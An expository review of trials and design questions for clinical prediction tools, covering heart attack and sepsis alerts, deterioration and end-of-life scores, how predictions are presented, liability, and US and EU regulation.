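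The timing may explain this, since the doctors had already committed to a plan. They may also have had nothing to add to it, because a high risk of death within a month doesn't identify the cause. It could reflect cancer, kidney failure or an infection that the doctor was already treating. For many patients, hospital admission is the main thing a doctor can do about an unexplained high risk, and 62.5% of all patients in the trial were admitted anyway. Asking every doctor whether the patient's death would surprise them may also have made doctors in the control group more careful than usual. That would hide some of the score's effect on admissions, but not its effect on the plans that doctors said they changed.

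### A heart attack tool that recommended treatment

RAPIDxAI, a trial by the South Australian group that had run RAPID-TnT, attached recommendations to its predictions. It dealt with raised troponin levels, which sensitive tests now find more often but which don't show what damaged the heart muscle. In a type 1 heart attack, a fatty plaque in a coronary artery ruptures and a clot forms. In type 2, something else, such as a very fast heartbeat, leaves the heart with less oxygen than it needs. Kidney disease and sepsis can also raise troponin without a heart attack. Statins, anti-clotting drugs and an angiogram are standard for type 1, but patients in the other groups often gain nothing from an angiogram.

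The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* describes a tool that gave doctors a probability for each type of damage, an estimate of the prognosis and recommendations for management. Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues (2025), in their paper of the same name, randomised 12 hospitals, six to the tool and six to usual care. Randomising whole hospitals avoids having one doctor treat patients in both groups, but with only 12 hospitals, differences in local habits may not balance out.

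The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected cardiac cause:

| | Tool | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within 6 months | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| Statin, if the tool's classification was type 1 | 81.8% (248 of 303) | 68.0% (187 of 275) |
| Angiogram, if the classification was not type 1 | 5.2% (66 of 1,265) | 9.4% (112 of 1,186) |

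The hazard ratio for the main outcome was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14). Treatment changed in the direction that guidelines recommend, and about 50 patients avoided an invasive procedure. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) also reports that, among patients who went straight home from the emergency department, 0.86% died or had a heart attack within 30 days in the hospitals with the tool, compared with 1.1% in the others.

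Better prescribing could hardly have changed the main outcome. The 14-percentage-point difference in statin prescribing means that about 42 more patients were prescribed one. If these patients had the whole group's event rate of 26%, and statins prevented a fifth of their events within six months, which is a generous assumption, there would have been about two fewer events. The hospitals using the tool recorded 408 events. The recommendations changed too few treatments, for too short a time, to produce a detectable difference, so the trial can't show that following them was useless.

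Medicom (2024) reports a more favourable exploratory analysis. Unlike the main analysis, it excluded 165 patients with ST-elevation heart attacks, which a doctor can usually recognise from the ECG without help, and dropped readmissions from the outcome. It found fewer cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks with the tool (hazard ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.99, p = 0.048). However, researchers who try several combinations of patients and outcomes will often find one that just reaches significance. A new trial in patients without ST elevation would have to confirm the benefit before a hospital could count on it.

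### Sepsis alerts

Patients with sepsis need antibiotics within hours, so a sepsis alert calls for urgent treatment. But treating a patient because of a false alert risks side effects and contributes to antibiotic resistance. The Danish GPs' experience with a misread AI result shows how easily a prediction can lead to unnecessary prescriptions.

The early version of Epic's sepsis model performed poorly when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the cut-off they studied, it flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Many of those patients were already receiving antibiotics. Of the nearly 7,000 patients flagged, 183, or one in 38, had sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly. Yang and colleagues describe an evaluation which found that Epic's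 updated model ranks patients much better, but accurate predictions before the first order don't establish that patients receive antibiotics sooner or survive more often.

The best-known claim of benefit is for TREWS, a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals whose alert came before any antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital that was 3.3 percentage points lower than that of the other patients after adjustment, a relative reduction of nearly a fifth. The senior author had founded a company that sells the system.

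Adams and colleagues compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly to a TREWS alert with patients who also had an alert but whose clinicians didn't respond quickly. A clinician who confirms sepsis within three hours may have a patient with a typical case, or a quieter ward with more time for each patient. Either would help the patient even if TREWS contributed nothing. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were, but it couldn't adjust for what made a clinician respond. The result is therefore stronger evidence for acting quickly on a correct alert than for installing the system.

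A randomised trial of a much simpler rule provides stronger evidence. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order on 45 wards of five Saudi Arabian hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The alert used only breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness, and prompted the ward's nurses to involve a doctor. After adjustment, the risk of death in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). As in other stepped-wedge trials, the estimate depends on how well the analysis separates the alert's effect from other changes over time. But because the order was random, enthusiasm for screening could not determine which wards started first, which is a large advantage over the TREWS study. The result also gives some reason to doubt that the gains will come mainly from better models.

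### Deterioration scores and ambulances

A deterioration score predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will soon collapse or need intensive care. Like RISKINDEX, it doesn't identify the cause. A hospital can still act on the score by sending it to someone whose job is to go and check on the patient.

At 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals, nurses in a remote centre monitored patients' risk scores so that ward staff did not have to. They reviewed the record of any patient above the cut-off and phoned a rapid response nurse in the hospital, who assessed the patient and agreed a plan with the doctor. Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients who crossed the cut-off after their hospital adopted the system with patients who crossed it before. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Kaiser introduced the system hospital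 by hospital but not in random order, so other improvements over those years could account for part of the difference.

Kollef and colleagues (2014) found less benefit in a smaller, randomised trial in St Louis. They assigned 571 ward patients with deterioration alerts to have the alert sent either to the rapid response team or to no one. Patients whose alerts went to the team were no less likely to need intensive care or to die, but they went home about a day sooner. A trial this size could easily have missed a 16% reduction in deaths, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the larger benefit was found in the study with the weaker design.

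Predictions can also help to decide who gets treatment first. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* by Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) describes a randomised trial at two Swedish sites where nurses answer emergency calls. When there weren't enough free ambulances for all the patients who needed a low-priority one, the nurse chose who got the first, with or without risk scores. This setting avoids two obstacles that affected the heart failure and emergency department trials, because the nurse gets the scores before choosing and can only choose between the waiting patients. A ranking therefore translates directly into an action. However, the patient most likely to deteriorate may not be the one whom an earlier ambulance would help most. The trial's primary outcome concerned where the ambulance went, so it measured the nurse's decision rather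 than the patient's health.

When hospitals choose tools, they seem to value predictions that are linked to an action. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, concludes that emergency departments have most readily adopted tools for problems where earlier recognition leads directly to a treatment. One of its examples predicts urinary tract infection and prints the risk in the laboratory report, so the doctor sees it just before deciding on antibiotics. Ready adoption shows where a prediction fits into doctors' existing work, but it is not evidence of benefit.

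### Predicted death and end-of-life care

For end-of-life planning, the risk of death is close to what a doctor needs to know. A patient who will probably die within months can benefit from talking about the care they want, whether or not any treatment would prevent the death. The prediction can lead to less treatment if the patient prefers comfort to another round of chemotherapy. It can also lead staff to give up on someone who might have recovered, as in the self-fulfilling predictions discussed later.

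At the University of Missouri's hospitals, a machine-learning model raised an alert for patients whose score exceeded 50%. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* compares the 16 weeks before the alerts began with the 43 weeks after. Staff recorded more advance directives (written instructions about future care) immediately after the launch, but recording had fallen steeply beforehand, so some of the rise may have been a return to normal. Palliative care consultations and orders not to attempt resuscitation did not improve. The model was much less accurate on the wards than in development, and the hospitals withdrew it after 16 months.

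This study is an interrupted time series, which compares a trend before and after a change. The design is better than a single before-and-after figure but can't exclude other causes. The 16-week baseline is also short for establishing a trend. Because the model failed, the study provides little evidence about whether an accurate one would have worked.

A trial at the University of Pennsylvania had a clearer result (Manz et al., 2020). It included 78 cancer clinicians and about 14,600 patients, and clinics started the intervention in random order. Each clinician received a weekly email showing how many conversations about serious illness they had held, compared with their colleagues, and listing up to six patients with appointments that week who had a high predicted risk of death. Clinicians who had not opted out also received a text reminder on the morning of the visit. Clinicians held these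 conversations at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients during the intervention, up from 3.6% before it.

A longer follow-up, published in 2023, found that fewer of the high-risk patients who died had received cancer drugs near the end of life, about 7.5% compared with 10.4%. Hospice enrolment and use of intensive care did not change. The conversations appear to have affected one treatment decision, but it isn't known whether they achieved their purpose of bringing these patients' care at the end of life closer to their wishes.

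The trial tested the prediction as part of a package that included reminders and a weekly email comparing clinicians with their colleagues. The emails might have increased conversations even if patients had been chosen in another sensible way, such as by listing everyone with advanced cancer. No group received the emails and reminders without the machine-learning score, so the trial shows that the package works but not how much the score contributed.

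### Language models in live clinics

Unlike a risk score, a language model can recommend in writing what the clinician should do. AI Consult, the tool in the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, did this during the consultation, while the clinical officer could still change the plan. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues found better treatment plans but no measurable benefit to patients.

Patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure were less likely to start treatment if their officer had the tool, although the drugs are cheap and the recommendation was routine and came in time. One possible reason is that the tool led officers to diagnose more mild cases, for which waiting is reasonable. Another is that a message about a missed diagnosis doesn't get a patient to buy tablets for a condition they can't feel.

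A trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston, applies the same idea in heart failure clinics. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Large Language Model-Generated Messages to Improve Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure* describes a language model that reads the patient's diagnoses, drugs, vital signs, laboratory results and recent notes. Before the visit, the cardiology clinician gets a short message from the model suggesting which heart failure drugs to start or adjust, and what to be careful about.

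This is close to what Ahmad asked for after REVEAL-HF. The message identifies a treatment the patient isn't receiving, which is more directly related to benefit than a risk of death is, and the safety notes cover patients who can't tolerate a drug. The trial was due to start enrolling in early 2026. Its results will be most useful if they include the doses patients actually take, because a patient can stop the drug a month after the clinician accepts the suggestion.

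### Does a score need to arrive early and name an action?

A common explanation for these results is that a score works only if it reaches the clinician before they have made a plan and tells them what to do:

| Trial or programme | Design | Before the plan? | Named an action? | Care changed? | Patients did better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-HF | Patients randomised | At order entry | No | No | No |
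| MARS-ED | Patients randomised | No | No | 1 in 644 | No difference found |
| RAPIDxAI | Hospitals randomised | During assessment | Yes | Yes | Not within 6 months |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinical officers randomised | During the visit | Yes | Partly | Not measurably |
| Pennsylvania cancer clinics | Clinics randomised to start dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Kaiser deterioration alerts | Staggered, not random | Yes | Yes, through a nurse | Yes | Probably |

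These trials better support the claim that predictions need to name an action than the claim that they need to arrive at the right time. The two trials that showed only a number did not change care, and all the others changed it at least partly. In REVEAL-HF, clinicians saw the risk while entering orders, which is about the best time to show it, but care did not change. The score clearly came too late only in MARS-ED, which also named no action, so that trial can't show whether the timing or the missing action mattered.

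Naming an action is also not enough to guarantee better health for patients, as the results from Australia and Kenya show, or a change in their care. CLP, a magazine for laboratory professionals, reports on PRESC1SE-MI, a trial of troponin testing presented in 2026. The trial covered 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals in 11 countries and compared two pathways, one with two tests an hour apart and one that took three hours. The faster pathway was as safe but did not shorten stays or increase discharges, perhaps because patients were waiting for something else. Both pathways told doctors what to do, so the trial tested the effect of telling them two hours earlier rather than the value of the instruction itself.

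Other explanations fit the failures about as well. Clinicians may have ignored the alerts, as Ahmad acknowledged in The Hospitalist's report. That could explain REVEAL-HF but not MARS-ED, where a researcher was present with the score and recorded the answer. Clinicians may also have already known the risk, which is plausible for a 77-year-old with heart failure, but in MARS-ED about half of the scores differed from what the doctor expected.

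A lack of effective treatment explains both trials fairly well. If k is close to zero for most high-risk patients, the doctors who didn't change their plans were right, and adding a recommendation to the score would have led to more treatment without more benefit. A hospital that accepts the usual explanation, that the problem is how the score is presented, will add a recommendation to its mortality score, while one that believes the problem is a lack of effective treatment will stop displaying the score and predict something it can act on.

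Besides using different wording, the successful programmes added staff, pressure or a service to the recommendation. Kaiser paid nurses to watch the scores and gave them a colleague to phone. The Pennsylvania clinicians knew that someone was counting their conversations. In the COACH trial, patients with low scores got a place at a rapid clinic. These additions might have helped even with a crude score or no score. The Saudi Arabian trial, where three vital signs were sufficient, also suggests this.

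None of these trials compared the same score with and without a recommendation. A hospital could do this by randomising patients to four groups, in which the doctor sees the score with or without a recommendation, either before or after writing down a plan. If a recommendation raised the share of changed plans from 1% to 5%, about 280 patients in each group would be enough to detect the increase. Finding out whether the changed plans were better for the patients would take a much larger trial.

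## How to present a prediction and who answers for the decision

A hospital that displays a prediction has to decide when it appears, what form it takes, whether advice comes with it and who receives it. These choices affect how well clinicians use the prediction. They also affect who should answer for a bad outcome, because a doctor can reasonably take responsibility for a prediction only if they had a fair chance to check it.

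### Before or after the doctor's own assessment

Showing a prediction early can alert the doctor to a disease they would have missed, but it can also focus their attention on the wrong one. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes this trade-off in a framework by Joann Elmore and two colleagues. Immediate output can bias the doctor's reading of a case, while delayed output may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. The framework is a research agenda and leaves the best timing open.

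Waiting to show a prediction also has a drawback, because doctors may rarely act on it. In MARS-ED, doctors saw the score only after making a plan, and they changed one of 644 plans. Many doctors would still choose this order. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten physicians a mock health record with an AI recommendation about a drug dose. Nine said they would start with the patient's summary, check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. Most also said they would disregard the recommendation if it disagreed with them, and a doctor who does both would use it only as reassurance.

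A possible compromise is to have the doctor commit to an estimate, but not a plan, before seeing the prediction. The doctor types in "about 10%", sees the prediction, and then writes orders. The estimate stays independent of the prediction, and the doctor doesn't have to reverse a decision to use the prediction. This takes a few seconds per patient, and none of the trials described here tested it against the alternatives. It also makes no sense for a deterioration alert that fires overnight when no doctor is assessing the patient, because the alert is meant to prompt an assessment.

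### Probability, colour or yes/no

A probability lets the doctor apply a threshold that suits the patient. Suppose the risk of a failed discharge is 3%. Using the thresholds worked out earlier, a patient with good follow-up (threshold 4%) could go home, and one without it (threshold 2%) should stay. A yes/no answer applies one threshold to both patients and hides how close the case was. Colour bands are quick to read but have a milder form of the same problem, as NYU's green label showed.

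However, a number between 0 and 100 is not always a probability. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed clinicians scores for three causes of respiratory failure. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each disease so that the model flagged about the same share of patients as had the disease in earlier data (31% for pneumonia, 8% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease). They then rescaled the scores to put every cut-off at 50. This made the three scales easy to compare, but a score of 55 meant "just above the cut-off", not a 55% chance of disease. A doctor who used it as a probability in Bayes' rule would get a meaningless answer. A hospital that displays such a score should label it as a score and show the probability separately.

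### A recommendation or a default

In *Higher Quality and Lower Cost from Improving Hospital Discharge Decision Making*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues tested how strongly software should push users to follow its advice. They recruited 105 fourth-year medical students and 20 resident physicians. Each participant managed up to 30 virtual patients, based on the records of real surgical patients, and decided on each simulated day whether to send them home. A successful discharge earned $5. A readmission earned nothing and used up one of the participant's 30 discharges.

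The software estimated the probability of readmission within 30 days, with an 80% confidence interval. It compared this with a target set 10% below the historical rate for similar patients. If the whole interval was below the target, it recommended discharge. If the estimate was above the target, it recommended keeping the patient. Otherwise, it displayed "Physician Judgment" and made no recommendation.

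Unlike the threshold in the discharge formula, this target doesn't depend on how much harm a readmission does. If 20% of patients usually return after an operation, the target is 18%. A recommendation to discharge therefore means that the patient is doing well for someone who has had that operation, but their risk of readmission can still be high.

One group saw only the health record. A second group also saw the probabilities, six charts of the clinical measurements that most influenced the model's predictions, and the recommendation. A third group saw the same screen, but the recommendation was the default, and anyone who disagreed had to click "Overrule and Enter Reasons". No group saw the probabilities without a recommendation, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the information alone.

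| | No support | Recommendation | Recommendation as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay before any readmission | 7.77 days | 7.16 days | 6.68 days |
| Readmitted, all patients | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Readmitted, high-risk patients | 13.5% | 12.7% | 10.8% |

After adjustment, the default shortened the stay by 0.9 days compared with no support (p = 0.012). The plain recommendation shortened it by 0.4 days, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The default also reduced readmissions of high-risk patients by 4.5 percentage points (p = 0.027), but the difference in readmissions across all patients was not significant.

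These results are stronger evidence that a default is better than no support than that it is better than an ordinary recommendation, because the regressions compare each version only with the group that had no support. Cox and colleagues also compared the two versions directly on earnings per simulated day. Earnings were higher with the default, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

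They suggest that having to give reasons makes people look harder at the evidence. As evidence for this, they point to the days marked "Physician Judgment", when there was no advice to overrule. Patients discharged on those days had stayed about half a day less in the default group than in the group with no support (p = 0.003). The plain recommendation made almost no difference. Participants may instead have discharged patients on those days to avoid having to explain the next day why they were keeping them.

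The experiment can't show whether patients would benefit. The researchers used the same statistical model to produce the advice and to decide who was readmitted, so a participant who spotted something the model had missed gained nothing by acting on it. Cox and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether people take up the model's information, and the default succeeded by that measure. (They later founded a company that may have business interests in healthcare.) Laboratory conditions also made a large difference. Participants didn't have to find nursing home places or wait for relatives to collect patients, and even those without support discharged patients after an average of 7.8 days, compared with the 10 days the real patients had stayed.

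A default is riskier on a real ward than in the laboratory, where participants had to click a button either way. In the version planned for hospitals, the software would start the discharge orders itself, so a discharge could begin before any doctor had read the recommendation. A more cautious design would ask doctors for reasons only when they discharge a patient the software advised keeping, since a wrong discharge usually does more harm than an extra night in hospital.

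### Advice about a patient who wants to leave

The virtual patients couldn't say how they felt, but in a later study, *Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog*, Cox, Leeds and colleagues had 38 medical students examine standardized patients, actors trained to portray a particular illness. Each student saw eight patients, four eager to go home and four reluctant. The same actor played the same patient as eager in one session and reluctant in another, with identical clinical data. A reluctant patient looked uncomfortable, complained of pain and nausea, and had nobody at home for much of the day.

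Half of the students had the software's advice. Their patients stayed 8.1 days on average, compared with 8.8 for the other students' patients. The control group had more women, and women had kept patients longer in the first experiment, but adjusting for sex and other characteristics did not reduce the effect. A patient's reluctance added about two days, a larger effect than the software's.

Students who saw the software's recommendations made decisions that matched them 63% of the time, compared with 59% for students who never saw them (p = 0.46). With virtual patients, the figures had been 78% and 63%. The software shortened stays even though agreement hardly changed, probably because it made students more likely to discharge patients when it recommended discharge. The separate figures for eager and reluctant patients suggest that students with the software discharged patients on about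 48% of the days when it recommended this, compared with about 38% for those without it. The paper's combined column gives these two numbers the other way round, probably by mistake.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the students were not over-relying on the software. That reasonably describes their behavior, but the study didn't test for automation bias, because the researchers never made the advice wrong on purpose. A student can consider the patient's feelings and still follow a recommendation based on an outdated blood test.

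The experiment could even support the opposite criticism, that students who kept a patient longer because of the acting gave the prediction too little weight. Readmission in the experiment depended only on the model, not on the actors' scripts. On a real ward, those students might have been right, because uncontrolled pain and having no one at home are good reasons to delay a discharge, and the model may include neither.

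The software may also have protected patients who wanted to leave too soon. On days when a patient was clearly not ready, the patient's eagerness to leave roughly doubled the odds of discharge among students without the software's advice (odds ratio 2.3, p = 0.066). There was no such increase among students with the advice. The result is borderline, but it suggests that predictions can help a doctor say no to a persuasive patient, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure.

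### Shown to everyone or sent to one person

A score available to every doctor may go unread, as at NYU. Kaiser sent its deterioration alerts to nurses whose job was to respond. Predictions could also go to case managers. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes a pilot in four units of an American hospital where 78% of case managers were using length-of-stay predictions by the sixth week. Average stays for complex discharges fell by 5% to 10% in the targeted units. The pilot compared each unit only with its own past, so the fall may have had other causes.

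A case manager can book transport but can't judge whether a patient is medically fit to leave. If only the case manager sees the prediction, the doctor may be pressured to approve a discharge without knowing what prompted it. The named person should therefore be responsible for acting on the prediction, but the doctor should also be able to see it.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

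A hospital can also use selective prediction, in which software withholds the outputs most likely to mislead and notifies the clinician that it has done so. Designers usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would without the software. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine American states.

The model had made 135 predictions about 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, one per patient for each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers selected 28 predictions on which the model was right only about 10% of the time. Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, half of the clinicians saw every prediction. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 selected predictions.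 They first had to pass a check that they understood the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

| Diagnoses where the model was mostly wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Disease absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Disease present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy. Clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but seemed to miss more diseases. Compared with no AI, the rise in missed diagnoses was not significant, but missed treatments rose significantly, by about 35% in relative terms.

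The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of that rise. The comparison between shown and hidden predictions is more reliable, because the researchers chose at random whether to show or hide them. Hiding the predictions halved the false diagnoses and left missed diagnoses about the same.

Although the clinicians passed the check, they may have taken a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. Either error would be dangerous at discharge, when clinicians can send a patient home with a disease they missed. A more explicit message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: check for it yourself", might help, but the study tried only one wording.

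A real hospital wouldn't know which predictions were wrong. The researchers chose them by hand with the answers in front of them, while working software would have to use a signal such as the model's uncertainty and would hide many correct predictions as well. The study's figures give a rough idea of when that is worthwhile. Showing a wrong prediction instead of hiding it cost about 8 points of accuracy (64% to 56%). On the diagnoses where the model was mostly right, seeing the prediction gained clinicians about 5 points (80% to 85%). If q is the probability that a prediction is right, hiding it is better when

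(1 − q) × 8 > q × 5

which means when q is below about 60%. This treats a missed disease and a false diagnosis as equally bad. If missing a disease is much worse, the case for hiding predictions weakens, because hiding them prevented only false diagnoses.

Cox's software offers a milder alternative. On "Physician Judgment" days it withheld the recommendation but still showed the probability and its interval, so the doctor could see that the case was uncertain. None of these studies compared the two approaches directly. Some radiologists misread CheXpert's middling probabilities, which is a reason to doubt that showing an uncertain number is harmless.

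### How much of the evidence to show

Designers disagree about whether to show doctors the data behind a prediction. One reason to show it is that the data can be wrong. In the Cleveland intensive care study, the model's data sometimes omitted a patient's dialysis. A doctor who knows a patient is on dialysis and sees "no dialysis" beside a low risk score can reject the score at once. Doctors also need to know which facts a model uses to tell whether they have information that it leaves out.

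The argument against is correlation neglect, which means counting the same evidence twice, as the Danish GPs did with one dipstick result despite a warning. Cox's screen could lead doctors to do the same, because the six charts beside the probability show the measurements that mattered most in calculating it. A doctor who sees a high risk of readmission and then a chart with a rising white cell count may raise their estimate twice for the same fact. Cox and colleagues didn't test the screen without the charts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

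Showing more information can also reduce trust for poor reasons. One physician in Mansi and Riedl's study said that if the AI's explanation left out a known risk of a drug, they would worry about everything else on the screen. The physicians judged the screen as a whole, including parts that the interviewers had told them did not come from AI.

The two sides are worried about different errors. Wrong inputs are probably uncommon but can make a prediction useless or dangerous. Double counting could affect almost every prediction, though usually by less. A screen should therefore help doctors find faulty data without presenting all the sound data as fresh evidence. It could list the facts the model has already counted, without their values, and highlight only inputs that are missing, old or implausible. The doctor could open the full data when something looked wrong. The list would not be enough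 by itself, since the Danish GPs ignored a similar warning, and the explanations in the earlier Jabbour study didn't protect clinicians from biased predictions. A trial would have to deliberately include both faulty inputs and repeated evidence, and count the errors under each design.

### What doctors fear about liability

Mansi and Riedl asked their ten physicians about mistakes, and legal worries came up unprompted. All ten feared that doctors would accept AI advice without thinking, which could count as negligence. One imagined an AI attributing a patient's chest pain to acid reflux, and the doctor treating the reflux and missing a heart attack. Another said that responsibility for prescribing is "still 100% on me".

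The physicians also worried about rejecting AI advice. One imagined being asked in a lawsuit why they had rejected a recommendation and how well they knew the guidelines they had relied on. Others were unsure how to document their decisions about AI advice or report its errors. Requiring doctors to record a reason whenever they overrule a default recommendation would help a hospital learn which overrulings were justified, but it would also create the records these doctors fear. A doctor who expects the form to appear in court may follow a bad recommendation to avoid filling it in.

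These ten people, mostly residents, were discussing a hypothetical system. Mansi and Riedl also cite research showing that doctors often misjudge their legal risk, but a mistaken fear of liability can still change treatment. That fear may also depend on the legal system, since the Danish GPs did not mention liability.

Who should be liable is also disputed. Mansi and Riedl quote a 2020 article by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, which argues that when an autonomous AI makes a diagnosis that a clinician wouldn't be comfortable making alone, the AI's creator, rather than the clinician, should carry full liability. The article agrees with a 2019 statement by the American Medical Association. The argument doesn't cover ordinary decision support, where the doctor makes the final decision. Several legal scholars would divide the risk among doctors, developers and hospitals.

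Responsibility is harder to assign when a system keeps learning. Sundholm, a legal scholar whom Mansi and Riedl cite, describes a tool that gets better at detecting an eye disease overall but worse at detecting one variant. A patient with that variant gets the wrong diagnosis. The doctor had good reason to trust a tool that outperformed most physicians, and current malpractice law may leave the patient without compensation.

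### What American and European rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support falls outside that oversight. In the version of 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- it does not analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG tracing
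- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines
- it supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

How a prediction is presented can therefore affect its legal status. A default that starts discharge orders comes closer to directing a doctor's judgement than a probability does. The prediction's time frame can also affect its status. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate the risk of future cardiovascular events. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

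According to CITI Program, which trains researchers, the FDA thinks software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth condition, apparently because nobody has time to review the recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. But the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance still doesn't define "time-critical". A discharge decision could be urgent when patients are waiting in corridors and routine the next morning.

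So that clinicians can review a prediction, the FDA recommends that software or its labelling describe the inputs, the data behind the algorithm, validation results and known limitations, and flag any inputs that are missing or unusual for the patient. Flagging faulty inputs meets the aims of both sides in the dispute over what to show, but displaying all the evidence encourages clinicians to count again what the prediction already includes. The guidance is not binding and concerns software makers, and it doesn't settle whether a doctor who followed a wrong prediction was negligent.

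The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk and puts duties on both their makers and the hospitals that use them. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

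These duties don't apply yet because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments were in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The date for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

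The duties may also be narrower for some tools. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where medical device law already has equivalent rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* explains that, under the provisional deal, features that only assist users would not automatically count as high-risk if their failure created no danger to health. A discharge score would have difficulty meeting that condition, because a wrong score can lead clinicians to send home a patient who needs to stay.

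### Oversight in a few seconds

Both sets of rules rely on a person who can check the software's output, but that person may have little time on a busy ward. NYU's model made a new prediction for every patient every half hour. A doctor with 20 patients would receive 960 predictions a day, and spending 30 seconds on each would take eight hours. In practice the doctor will look at a few, mostly when something has changed.

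Even a few minutes may not be enough time to check the advice. After the first simulated day, the students in the standardized patient study had 2 minutes 45 seconds to read the record, look at the advice and see the patient. They still used their own judgement, but nobody tested whether they would have caught an error. One of Mansi and Riedl's physicians said that on a busy day it is tempting not to have to think.

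A doctor with only seconds per alert can notice an obviously wrong prediction, such as a low risk score for a patient who is struggling to breathe. But they don't have time to check whether the inputs are current, identify what information the model lacks, and avoid double-counting evidence it already used. Treating a click on "accept" as proof of oversight would hold the doctor responsible for checks they had no time to do.

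The FDA partly recognises this by keeping urgent software under device regulation instead of relying on the doctor's review. But a regulator's review of a model can't catch errors in an individual patient's data, such as a blood pressure reading that belongs to someone else. For urgent alerts, the hospital can assign that check to someone who has time for it, as Kaiser did with its remote nurses, and agree beforehand on what an alert should trigger.

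Discharge usually allows more time, so the rules' assumption is more realistic there. A hospital can reserve ten minutes for the decision and specify what the review must include. Medicare's rule for insurers is a useful model because it requires a fresh assessment of the patient, not just a chance to review a prediction. With that time, the doctor can fairly answer for the judgement about the patient. The hospital should answer for the threshold, timing and default it chose, and the developer should answer for predictions that are wrong even when the data are right.

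## How to check that patients are better off after a tool is introduced

After launching a prediction tool, a hospital will usually check that the tool's predictions are still accurate. The hospital can't learn from that check whether patients are better off, because predictions change care, and care changes the outcomes used to judge the predictions. A self-fulfilling prediction changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely, so it can harm patients and look more accurate as a result.

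### How a harmful model can look accurate

Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into a high-risk group of 100, of whom 40 die, and a low-risk group of 100, of whom 10 die. With only two groups, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the share of deaths that occurred in the high-risk group (40 of 50, or 80%) and the share of survivors who were in the low-risk group (90 of 150, or 60%). The AUROC is therefore 0.70.

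The hospital then decides that treating the high-risk group is futile and stops, and deaths in that group rise by 20, to 60. The model has now rated 60 of the 70 patients who died as high-risk and 90 of the 130 who survived as low-risk. Its AUROC rises to 0.77, so it seems to have improved even though more patients died.

| Invented example | Deaths, high-risk group | Deaths, low-risk group | All deaths | AUROC |
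|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.70 |
| Hospital withholds treatment from the high-risk group | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.77 |
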